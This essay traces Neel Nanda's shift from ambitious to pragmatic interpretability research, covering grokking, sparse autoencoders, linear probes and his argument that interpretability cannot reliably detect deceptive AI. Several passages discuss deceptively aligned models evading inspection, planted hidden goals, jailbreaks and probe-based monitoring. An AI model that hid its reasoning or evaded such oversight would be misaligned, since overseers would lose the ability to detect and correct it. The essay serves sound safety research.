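# Neel Nanda's shift from ambitious to pragmatic interpretability

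## What Nanda hoped for from interpretability in 2022 and 2023

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. After a mathematics degree at Cambridge, he worked at the AI company Anthropic under Chris Olah, who led its interpretability research. He then did independent research and wrote teaching material for newcomers before joining DeepMind in early 2023. Mechanistic interpretability uses a neural network's internals to understand or explain its behaviour. In 2022 Nanda hoped it could show whether an AI system was deceiving its developers. By 2025, in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, he had given up on detecting deception with near-certainty and regarded interpretability as one tool among several.

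### Reading a network from the inside

A neural network contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network does some task well. As the network processes an input, it computes more numbers, called activations. Anyone with access to the network can read all these numbers, but it is much harder to work out what procedure they implement, because no programmer wrote it. In a February 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about research on existential risk from AI, Nanda compared working out this procedure to recovering a program's source code from the compiled file that a computer runs.

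Researchers look for features and circuits inside a network. A feature is a concept or property that the network represents in its activations, and a circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a recognisable computation. For example, a language model receives "Eiffel Tower" as several fragments of text, and Nanda expected that a circuit joins them into a single feature for the landmark. Neurons are the smallest units of a network's layers. The work is harder because many of them respond to several unrelated things rather than each standing for one feature. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them.

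The alternative is a black-box method, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning it writes out. Nanda worried that models could deceive people who relied on these methods. He pointed to an AI system that played Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. If such a system proposes a joint invasion of Germany, its words are the same whether it plans to keep the bargain or break it. The messages alone give little evidence of its plan, but somebody who understood the computation behind them could in principle tell which it was.

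### A network that adds by rotating

Nanda's best evidence that such understanding was possible came from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, a miniature version of the networks behind today's language models, to add numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 wraps round from 120 to 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly memorised these pairs but failed on the rest. Then, after around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

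Nanda found that the trained network turns addition into rotation. It works as follows:

1. The network converts each input into an angle. For a frequency w = 2πk/113, with k a whole number, it represents a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. It multiplies these together to get the angle of the sum, using the school identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and its counterpart for the sine.
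3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a+b−c)), which is again a simple combination of terms it already has.
4. It does this at five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results. The answer with the highest total wins.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Since 113 is prime, that happens here only when a+b−c is a multiple of 113, which means c is the right answer. Angles repeat after each full turn, so the sum needs no separate step to wrap around at 113. One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but only by a small margin. For 100 + 20 and k = 14, the correct answer 7 scores 1 and the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998. Using several frequencies widens the margin because their waves all peak at the right answer and interfere with one another elsewhere. At k = 35, 15 scores −0.99, and if all five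 frequencies count equally, 7 gets a total of 5 and 15 gets about 1.4.

Because it is easy to see patterns in a mass of numbers, the researchers checked their explanation in several ways. The formula in step 3 explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Of the 512 neurons in the middle layer, 433 closely followed a simple expression at a single frequency, and replacing those neurons with the expressions did not change accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output seriously hurt performance, while removing everything else improved it, reducing the error measure by 70%. An explanation that did not describe what the network was doing would have failed that test. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, a 2023 interview, Nanda called this the algorithm he was most confident was really there.

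The same understanding explained the sudden jump. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies through training and found that the rotation algorithm grew steadily between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while performance on unseen pairs stayed flat. Performance jumped afterwards, as the network shed its memorised answers. A measure that changes before behaviour does is attractive to anyone who fears that dangerous abilities may appear without warning.

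The paper's results were limited. The analysis took a great deal of manual effort, its measures applied to one task, and it gave no way to predict when a jump would come. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) described Fourier transforms, the mathematics of frequencies used in the analysis, as elegant but specific to modular addition. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), networks trained with different settings can learn different mechanisms for the same sum. With multiplication, researchers at first found a dense mess of frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traced the mess to the use of the wrong transform and showed, with the right one, that the network reduces multiplication to addition. This finding supports the belief that networks contain legible structure, but it also means that the structure can stay hidden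 until somebody guesses the right mathematics, and nobody knows what mathematics would reveal deceit.

### The longlist

In March 2022, while still at Anthropic, Nanda published *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*. He wrote it in one to three hours and called its contents scattered, early-stage thoughts. It collected 19 arguments he had heard for why interpretability research would reduce existential risk, and he asked a small discussion group to rate them. The published list also includes a twentieth argument that nobody ranked. The table sorts the arguments by what interpretability is supposed to do, with the group's rank in brackets. "Alignment" here means getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend.

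| Purpose | Arguments and rank |
|---|---|
| Inform research | Speeding up alignment research generally (1); evidence for or against theorised dangers (4); predicting future systems (7); forecasting sudden jumps (11) |
| Check models | Auditing for deception (2); auditing a finished model for any misalignment (3); auditing during a training run (10) |
| Shape training | Checking alignment at each step when AI systems help to oversee their successors (5); catching misalignment before a model can hide it (6); rewarding right reasons as well as right actions (8); building an interpretability tool into the training objective (13) |
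| Make use of AI systems | Training AIs to interpret stronger AIs (9); learning from a model's knowledge without deploying it (17) |
| Change institutions | Expectations of inspection before release (12); a research culture that understands failures (14) and notices its own ignorance (16); regulation (18); trust between rival developers (19) |
| No specific theory | Understanding black boxes is bound to help somehow (15) |

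Nanda made the ratings off the cuff and told readers not to take them seriously. Still, two of the top three arguments were about checking a trained model. The third-ranked argument, the full audit, was the most controversial of the highly rated arguments.

Nanda was keener on that idea than the rest of the group because training rewards or penalises a model's outputs but gives no feedback on how the model represents its thoughts internally. A system could become very good at producing deceptive outputs without any practice at disguising the computation behind them. Nanda compared this to having his own mind read by sophisticated aliens. Even if he knew they were doing it, he would have no idea how to think deceptive thoughts in a way that evaded their tools. This reasoning also made him distrust any plan to put interpretability tools into training, where optimisation pressure would probably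 break them.

Others in the group had the reverse intuition. A model that knew about the scanner might learn to act on habits of thought it had already formed, and so do harm without any deceptive thinking during the scan. But tools used during training might steer it away from deception altogether. A model skilled at deception could evade the tool, but training would first have to produce a less skilled one, which the tool would catch.

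The alien argument removes only one obstacle, active concealment. It doesn't show that humans can read the computation at all, because the aliens in the story already have working tools. The argument also assumes that the model gets no feedback from audits, but a developer who keeps retraining a model until it passes the audit has started to supply that feedback.

In 2022, Nanda saw detecting deception as a fallback in case interpretability turned out harder than he hoped. He described it as a much lower bar than a full audit, and said it might be feasible by inspecting random bits of a model and identifying the features and circuits there.

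### Two hundred problems and a bet on small models

In December 2022, Nanda published *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a long research agenda for other people to carry out. He sorted the problems into nine areas: toy language models, circuits in real language models, small algorithmic tasks, superposition, how structure forms during training, tools and automation, image models, reinforcement learning, and the features that language models learn. He tried to rank the problems by difficulty, and he wrote for someone excited about the field who had done some preparation and wanted a problem they might make progress on. The agenda came with a getting-started guide, a 33,000-word explainer, and TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting models.

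Much of the agenda assumed that studying small models would help researchers understand large ones. The main support for this was the induction head, a circuit that continues repeated text. If "Neel Nanda" has occurred earlier in a document and "Neel" appears again, the circuit predicts "Nanda". Nanda and his colleagues at Anthropic found it in toy models with two layers, then in every model they examined, up to 13 billion parameters. He later told The Inside View that he had also found induction heads in DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. This was a success for the small-model strategy, but a narrow one, because finding the same component in a large model doesn't explain what the rest of that model does. When the host of AXRP asked how well such insights would hold at a different scale, Nanda said he was confused about it too, and called it an empirical question on which there was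 little data.

In July 2024 Nanda added a note to the agenda calling it fairly out of date, partly because it left out sparse autoencoders, a feature-extraction technique that by then dominated the field. He later co-authored a successor, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

The AXRP interview is the best record of how confident he was at the time. He found the case for checking particular systems more compelling than the case for a general science of deep learning, which he thought might be net harmful if it helped companies build stronger AI faster. He saw success as a matter of degree. A method that let a large team spend two years looking for misalignment in one system would be "reasonably useful, not incredibly useful". One that gave a reasonable idea in a day of whether a system was deceptive would be more useful, and automated checks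 would be more useful still. He expected that if a frontier model ("like GPT-5", then unreleased) were ever fully reverse-engineered, AI systems would do most of the labour. He called this an ambitious goal that the field was not close to reaching, and said of its abilities at the time that "we're currently just kind of bad at everything".

Nanda thought a deception detector was possible and worth a large effort, based on a few small circuits that he understood very well. He never promised that one could be built.

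### Segerie's critique and the replies

Seventeen months after the longlist, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) tried to refute it in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He taught AI safety courses in France and regretted steering too many students towards interpretability. He thanked Nanda, among others, for feedback.

His most general objection was that other methods could probably achieve the goals of interpretability more easily. For example, researchers had not used interpretability to predict grokking, but had observed it first and explained it afterwards. An appendix to *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* goes through the longlist by number, and its most common verdict is "not the most direct way". Segerie preferred to support regulation and norms with tests of what models do, and to improve coordination through governance work and outreach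 to experts.

Segerie had more specific objections about deception. He did not see how reverse-engineering a random circuit would help. Even a complete inventory of features might not, since a feature that responds to guns could belong to a dangerous system or to one that merely recognises guns. He also quoted the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger on a deeper problem, which is that a deceptively aligned model need not be thinking about deception when someone inspects it, just as a robot that cleans a factory doesn't plan for being in a jungle. This is a direct problem for the alien analogy, because a mind-reader can only find thoughts that are there. Segerie wrote that if DeepMind ever announced it had caught a model deceiving, ordinary prompting would most likely have been enough to catch it.

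Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, disagreed strongly. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that novel science shouldn't be judged by whether it has a worked-out path to impact. He thought interpretability was the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and that this was reason enough to do it. He conceded that too many junior researchers had probably chosen it. Segerie answered that this reasoning would excuse any research programme from scrutiny. Ngo's argument justifies basic research, but it gives no reason to expect that the research will produce an audit for deception in particular, or produce one in time.

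Rohin Shah, who worked on alignment at DeepMind, defended the work on different grounds. He saw it as a bet on new capabilities for alignment researchers, such as letting AI systems in a debate criticise each other's internal reasoning as well as their stated arguments. He had already become less excited about manual circuit analysis of algorithmic tasks, such as the modular addition paper. He wanted more work on practical tasks, such as fixing a fault in a model. He thought a task "keeps you honest" because a researcher who has misunderstood the model will fail at it. Nanda's team reached much the same view two years later.

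Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, left a more skeptical comment, and Shah mostly agreed with it. Greenblatt thought that mechanistic interpretability, in the narrow sense of building up from neurons and circuits, would have to succeed very ambitiously to be useful at all. He estimated that an adequate explanation of a trillion-parameter model might run to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Researchers would also need to understand almost any randomly chosen part of the model very well, whereas he thought existing explanations covered only hand-picked parts and explained those badly. He saw no obvious easier way to answer questions like whether a model is deceptively aligned. If he is right, even Nanda's lower bar would be hard to meet.

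In a later review of his own post, Segerie wrote that calling deception auditing "out of reach" had become a little too strong, and that sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected. He still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat the classical alternatives at a practical goal on a realistic task.

Nanda returned to *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* at the end of 2023 and said that he largely agreed with Ngo and Shah. He wrote that the key point, that interpretability can help in many ways, "basically stands". He wavered on how much to think about theories of impact day to day, but thought it better to have several in mind than to reason backwards from "a specific and fragile theory of change". The year before, he had defended one such theory, the audit for deception, against his own discussion group.

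## Experiments that tried to take language models apart

After explaining how a tiny network adds numbers, Nanda wanted to explain something a real language model does, and his DeepMind team chose factual recall. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of five posts, studied how an open model called Pythia 2.8B completed sentences such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The sentences were about 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

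They picked facts because they expected to find superposition there. A model benefits from storing as many facts as it can. It also never has to recall facts about Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth at the same point in a text, so those facts can share neurons without interfering with each other.

In the first stage, the team successfully reduced the model to the parts that recall an athlete's sport. Two early attention layers, which move information between words, combine the pieces of the name. Five layers of about 10,000 neurons each then turn the name into a representation from which a simple classifier can identify the sport. The reduced model still gave the correct sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

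The team then tried to work out how those 50,000 neurons do it. One idea was that single neurons detect a full name in one step, firing for "Michael" and "Jordan" together but for neither alone. But the signals reaching the neurons nearest the answer already depended on the combination, so earlier neurons must have started combining the names. Another idea was that the first few layers scramble each name into a unique code, which later layers look up. A pure code carries no information about sport, so a classifier reading those first layers should do no better than guessing, but its accuracy improved from layer to layer. A weaker version of the idea might still be true, but the team found it very hard to prove or rule out.

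The researchers also trained toy networks to memorise random labels for pairs of whole numbers. These networks were no easier to interpret, even though the researchers had all the data.

Their explanation was that memorised facts have very little structure to find. Addition follows a rule, and a network that learns the rule must represent its steps somewhere. No rule connects Tim Duncan with basketball and George Brett with baseball, so the network needs something like a giant lookup table. Training does not favour a table that people can follow. The team gave up after six or seven person-months. They suspected that the mechanism might be fundamentally uninterpretable but were far from sure, and they conceded that 1,500 facts were too few to constrain 50,000 neurons.

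Nanda and colleagues called the failure meaningful evidence against the possibility of fully reverse-engineering a model. It did not make them much more pessimistic about interpretability's value for safety, because they thought researchers could study what later layers do with facts without understanding how the model looks them up. Nanda later wrote that the project had usefully moved him away from ambitious interpretability.

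### Sparse autoencoders

Studying what a model represents, without explaining how it computes it, needs some way to list the features in an activation. The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, seemed to offer one. It is a second network with a large dictionary of candidate features, each of which has its own direction d. Given an activation x, the SAE assigns each feature a strength f, which is nearly always zero, and adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths:

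x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here b is a constant and x̂ is the SAE's copy of the activation. Training adjusts the dictionary to make the following sum as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of features with non-zero strength)

The first term is the reconstruction error, which grows as the copy differs more from the original. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the number of features in use. The number λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up to use fewer features.

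If superposition is right and a model uses only a few of its features on any one input, the shortest accurate description of an activation should identify those features. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the December 2025 post that announced the Google DeepMind team's change of direction, says SAEs were attractive because they might give an interpretable representation of any activation, which would make much else in the field easier. The team spent much of 2024 working on SAEs.

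The training objective rewards short, accurate descriptions but does not directly reward meaningful features, so SAEs do not always learn them. The penalty depends only on how often features fire on average, so two features that each fire on 5% of words receive the same penalty as one that fires on 9.9% and another that fires on 0.1%. The DeepMind team found that SAEs learned some features that fired very often and seemed to mean little, and had to add another penalty to suppress them. Other features respond to spelling as much as meaning. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists one from Google's Gemma 3 27B that fires on "fact" in "factually" and "fact sheets", but apparently also in "factories".

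An SAE's copies of a model's activations also lose information. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that using the copy at one layer usually cut the model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Nanda replied that this seemed true, though the conversion to computing power was difficult, and added, "I think we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality."

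An SAE may reconstruct its input well and still learn the wrong features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew in advance. Three of four leading SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data while recovering only 7–9% of the features. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the DeepMind team looked for tasks that a good SAE should do well.

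### Losing to a linear probe

The simplest alternative is a linear probe. Researchers collect examples with and without some property, record the model's activations on each example, and train a classifier that multiplies each number in the activations by a weight and adds the results. A high total indicates the property is present. Training the probe requires labelled examples, and its thousands of weights are not an explanation by themselves.

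Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a DeepMind group that included Nanda, compared the two methods in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They tested how well each method detected harmful intent in users' requests, using activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are worded to get around a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count.

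The group trained on 4,046 examples and kept 1,014 similar ones for checking. A third set of 3,850 examples came from different collections and used different tricks. For instance, the training set included a role-play jailbreak called "cocky genius" and requests to count words, while the third set had a role-play jailbreak called "evil confidant" and requests for synonyms.

They expected the SAE to do better than the probe on the unfamiliar set. A linear probe can use any pattern that separates the training examples, including accidents of how the data was collected. A classifier restricted to a few meaningful features, such as danger and violence, should have less room to do this, so it should still work when the phrasing changes. This prediction followed clearly from the belief that interpretable classifiers are more robust. Testing it gave SAEs a fair chance, since nobody expected them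 to beat a probe on the kind of data it was trained on.

The results went the other way:

| Classifier | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | Perfect (1.0) | Almost perfect (0.999) |
| Best single SAE feature | Failed to fit even the training examples | Below the linear probe, though close in some cases after extra SAE training |
| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

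Each score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The group also trained linear probes on the SAE's copies of the activations. These probes scored 0.0018 lower than ordinary probes on familiar test data but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data, which suggests that the copies had lost some of the information that marks a request as harmful.

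The linear probe scored 0.999, so the SAE could at best have matched it. The comparison was also slightly unfair to the SAE. The group had learned from an SAE feature for question marks that only the harmless training examples contained questions, and it removed this difference before training any of the classifiers. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to treat a question mark as a sign that an example was harmless.

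Smith and colleagues were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should win. "Harmful intent" may not reduce to a few basic concepts, or the SAE may have missed the right ones. The SAE may also have represented the accidental patterns as neatly as the real ones, in which case making a classifier sparse would not favor the real ones. The result is evidence against the prediction but doesn't show which of its assumptions failed.

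The result on one task alone would not have changed the team's plans, but other groups were getting similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), which Nanda co-authored, tested SAE classifiers on a wide range of datasets under difficult conditions, such as scarce data and wrong labels. SAEs sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but the researchers found no combination of methods including SAEs that consistently beat the best combinations without them.

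SAEs had also seemed useful for finding bad data. One feature was about as accurate as the dataset's error-ridden labels at predicting whether sentences were grammatical. But simpler methods could find such problems too. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and that promising SAE results had repeatedly misled them until they looked hard for a strong method to compare against.

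SAEs also gave poor results in unlearning (removing chosen knowledge from a model) and steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations). Smith and colleagues cited Farrell and colleagues on unlearning and Wu and colleagues on steering. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. Anthropic reported a slight SAE advantage in detecting misuse of biology, which came from taking each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this method did not consistently beat a more flexible kind of probe.

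The DeepMind team made SAE research a lower priority. It thought the large investment had made most sense when SAEs might transform the whole field, which now seemed unlikely. Nanda told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called really simple and really boring.

### What sparse autoencoders are good for

A linear probe only works if someone already knows what to look for. An SAE produces candidate features without needing labels. The best evidence for SAEs comes from researchers who did not know what they would find.

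In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, one group of researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and SAEs helped others, who did not know the goal, to uncover it. This comes closer than a classification test to what Nanda wanted from an audit in 2022. But the investigators also had a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious and had been used to plant the goal. Google DeepMind therefore described some of the solutions as a fancy form of semantic search (searching text by meaning) and doubted that they would work on a model that had developed a goal by itself. Ordinary semantic search, which needs no access to the model's internals, also did well at this task.

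Researchers also used SAEs to find features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a person or thing. Changing one of these features altered how readily the model said it didn't know. Many changes to a model's activations could interfere with that answer, so the effect alone would mean little. The DeepMind team found this one interesting because the search for the feature had not involved refusals to answer.

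Nguyen and colleagues found that SAEs seemed better than other methods for building classifiers to detect personal information, but the other methods did better when all the data was in English.

From these experiments, Google DeepMind concluded that SAEs are powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but that a researcher with a clear target should build a dataset of examples instead. The team still announced a new collection of SAEs and related tools for Google's Gemma 3 models, called Gemma Scope 2, on 22 December 2025, three weeks after announcing its change of direction. It had changed what it expected of SAEs and how it would measure progress. The team had learned little about whether SAEs were useful from improving the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity.

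### The 2026 case for reading neurons directly

Researchers developed SAEs because individual neurons seemed unreadable. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this impression was mistaken. Cammarata had worked with Chris Olah to find the early evidence for superposition, so the essay was partly a retraction. Cammarata returned to InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with a famous neuron that responded to both cats and cars. The neuron turned out to detect a V shape common to both.

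Researchers in the early studies could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general, while larger versions had neurons for particular kinds of car. This counts against the idea that lack of space forces a network to mix unrelated concepts, because the small versions should then have mixed them the most.

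Cammarata reported a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. He treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves, and estimated that about 90% of the halves had one main function. Roughly another 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

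Better tools and newer models may explain much of that jump, but so may looser counting. Cammarata thinks that neurons take on new jobs related to their old ones, as when a neuron for "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call them unrelated. He warned that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the count includes.

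In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported more careful measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word through only some of its parts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those parts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only a neuron's description, another model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. When a strongly firing neuron was removed, predictions based on its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

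These experiments do test the descriptions, but not very strictly. Random text is an easy comparison because a description that gets only the topic right will usually pass. The 73% covers strong activations, which are the easiest to describe. Average prediction error is a weak guide to rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in one text in a million, leaving out the neurons responsible could have almost no effect on the average.

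Nanda found the essay interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reported that he also thought it stretched the word "readable" too far. Both the MIT Technology Review and IBTimes UK articles appeared three weeks before Goodfire's measurements. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical AI alignment group, was harsher, writing that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

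Other research supports parts of Goodfire's case. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found in January that a model's workings can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases (the tool is called John the Ripper). In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

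They also returned to the problem that *Fact Finding* had failed to solve. Making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. So facts may be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable, which is a more hopeful conclusion than Nanda's team had reached in 2023. It is still some way from the account that team wanted of how the weights turn a particular name into a particular sport.

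That gap matters for the ambitious goal because a complete explanation has to cover how neurons work together as well as what each one does. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed when the rise in prediction error was held at Goodfire's 2.9%. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per word as the smallest. Explaining a single answer could therefore get harder as models grow, even if every neuron is perfectly clear.

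Readable neurons could be useful long before anyone has a complete explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested them on safety tasks. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, but classifiers trained on labelled examples were usually better at detecting harmful text.

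## The argument that interpretability cannot reliably rule out deception

Even a complete list of what each neuron does might not show whether a model is deceiving the people who oversee it. In May 2025 Nanda argued, in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, that no current line of research will settle that question with high confidence. The post, which he wrote in a personal capacity, starts from an argument he had once believed:

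1. A sufficiently capable deceptive AI can say whatever its overseers want to hear, so its good behaviour proves little.
2. It would find it much harder to fake the computation that produces its words.
3. So overseers can only know whether an AI is deceptive by looking at that computation.

His 2022 comparison with mind-reading aliens relied on the second step, which he still accepts. Two months after the post, he told 80,000 Hours that if he were locked in a room planning an escape, a good brain scan would be harder to evade than someone reading his notebook over his shoulder. He rejects the third step. A computation that is hard to fake can also be hard to read. Nanda called the argument "an isolated demand for rigor", because its proponents hold behavioural tests to a strict standard while assuming that interpretability has no equally deep problems.

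Nanda was responding to *The Urgency of Interpretability* by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei compared testing a model's behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may be informative but shouldn't be relied on. He wanted something like an MRI scan for AI, with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it to fix what they found, and scan it again. Amodei would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He thought the work was urgent because AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

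Nanda originally presented his post as a rebuttal of the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. On a closer reading, he found that Amodei had not explicitly made that claim. He apologised, changed the framing, and stressed that he used to hold the view he was criticising. He stood by the rest of the post because Amodei does describe interpretability as a realistic path to reliable detection, and Nanda no longer believed that it was one.

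### Six reasons for doubt

Nanda's most familiar reason is that the tools miss things. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, while Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the concepts in the model. The 2026 work on readable neurons gives some hope of a fuller list, which would help, but it would still be unclear what to look for on it. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that deception might have its own concept inside a model, or it might emerge from many simple rules of thumb acting together.

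Researchers also lack a ground truth to check their explanations against. Nanda's example was ROME, a method from David Bau's research group for editing facts in a model. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model gave train directions to Rome when someone asked how to reach the tower. The edit seemed to have replaced the stored fact. Later work suggested that such edits leave the old fact in place and add a stronger one that overrides it, which would also explain the train directions. If a user mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, an edited model could answer "Rome".

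Ground truth is even harder to establish for deception, because a false statement may be a lie, an honest mistake, or the product of rules that involve no belief. The 2025 auditing experiment had a ground truth only because researchers had planted the goal in the model.

Models also seem to have a long tail of messy heuristics. When a model answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball, it may look up the fact, but it may also give a little weight to the word "Jordan" and to basketball being a common sport. Nanda compared a full account of this to knowing that he was speaking 1% faster because he had slept half an hour less. This is the weakest of his reasons when applied to deception, because he guessed that important capabilities, including deception, belong to the cleaner part of the model, though he couldn't be sure. A model that keeps up a lie across many situations has to keep track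 of what it is hiding, which seems more likely to need an organised mechanism than a collection of special cases.

It is also difficult to prove that a model has no mechanism for deception. Finding one is informative, but if researchers search and find nothing, the mechanism may be absent or they may have missed it. Nanda asked how much of a model researchers would have to understand for a failed search to be reassuring, and whether 90%, 99% or 99.99% would be enough. The other problems all make a search less thorough, while this one limits how much even a thorough search can show. One commenter replied that overseers need only learn whether deception is rising or falling from one generation of models to the next. That question is easier to answer, but it requires a measure of deception that is comparable across generations.

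Nanda doubted researchers could count on such a measure. Most of the best results came from toy models or older language models. He expected some findings to hold as models scaled, such as the tendency of models to represent concepts as directions in their activations. But he would not be surprised if a reasoning model represented deception differently from an ordinary one. He thought scaling was a tractable problem, but that it would probably take a lot of work by AI systems, which would add their own errors.

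Finally, a capable model might learn to organise its computation in ways that particular tools cannot read.

### What the claim covers

These reasons count against near-certainty, which Nanda suggested in a footnote meant roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome. He added that his argument did not depend on the figure. His argument was about superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people, and about research by humans within current paradigms. He was "not that confident" in the stronger claim that interpretability will never be truly reliable however far human science progresses.

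He was equally pessimistic about every other method. He saw three options: not building superintelligence, relying on less powerful AIs to research better safeguards, or deploying superintelligence without reliable safeguards and "roll[ing] the dice".

Nanda exempted the case of large numbers of AI systems doing research from his argument because he did not feel able to predict what they might discover. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged its newest model well below its human researchers at AI research and development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that he expected the systems of the next few years to increasingly drive their own development.

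Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be "an incredibly big deal" to seeing a high chance that it would be a medium one. He thought a moderately reliable way of finding deceptive AI would be extremely helpful, but he didn't expect a guarantee from any field. He compared such a guarantee to one that a particular person will never betray you. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, introduced the conversation by saying that the most ambitious vision of the field was "probably dead". Nanda said more mildly that it "just hasn't worked out very well", that it had been worth trying, and that nobody was wrong to keep working on neurons.

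### A portfolio of imperfect tests

Even if no single test is reliable, developers can combine several. Nanda distinguished evaluation, which tests a model thoroughly and can be slow and expensive, from monitoring, which runs while people use the model. Monitoring has to be cheap because it adds to the cost of running a model such as Google's Gemini.

Linear probes suit monitoring because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway and can detect things that its answer does not reveal. In the DeepMind experiments on harmful requests, jailbreaks often got the model to help, but a probe could still detect from activations earlier in the computation that the request was harmful. The jailbreak had stopped that information from leading to a refusal. Nanda warned that few people had yet had the chance to attack monitors built this way.

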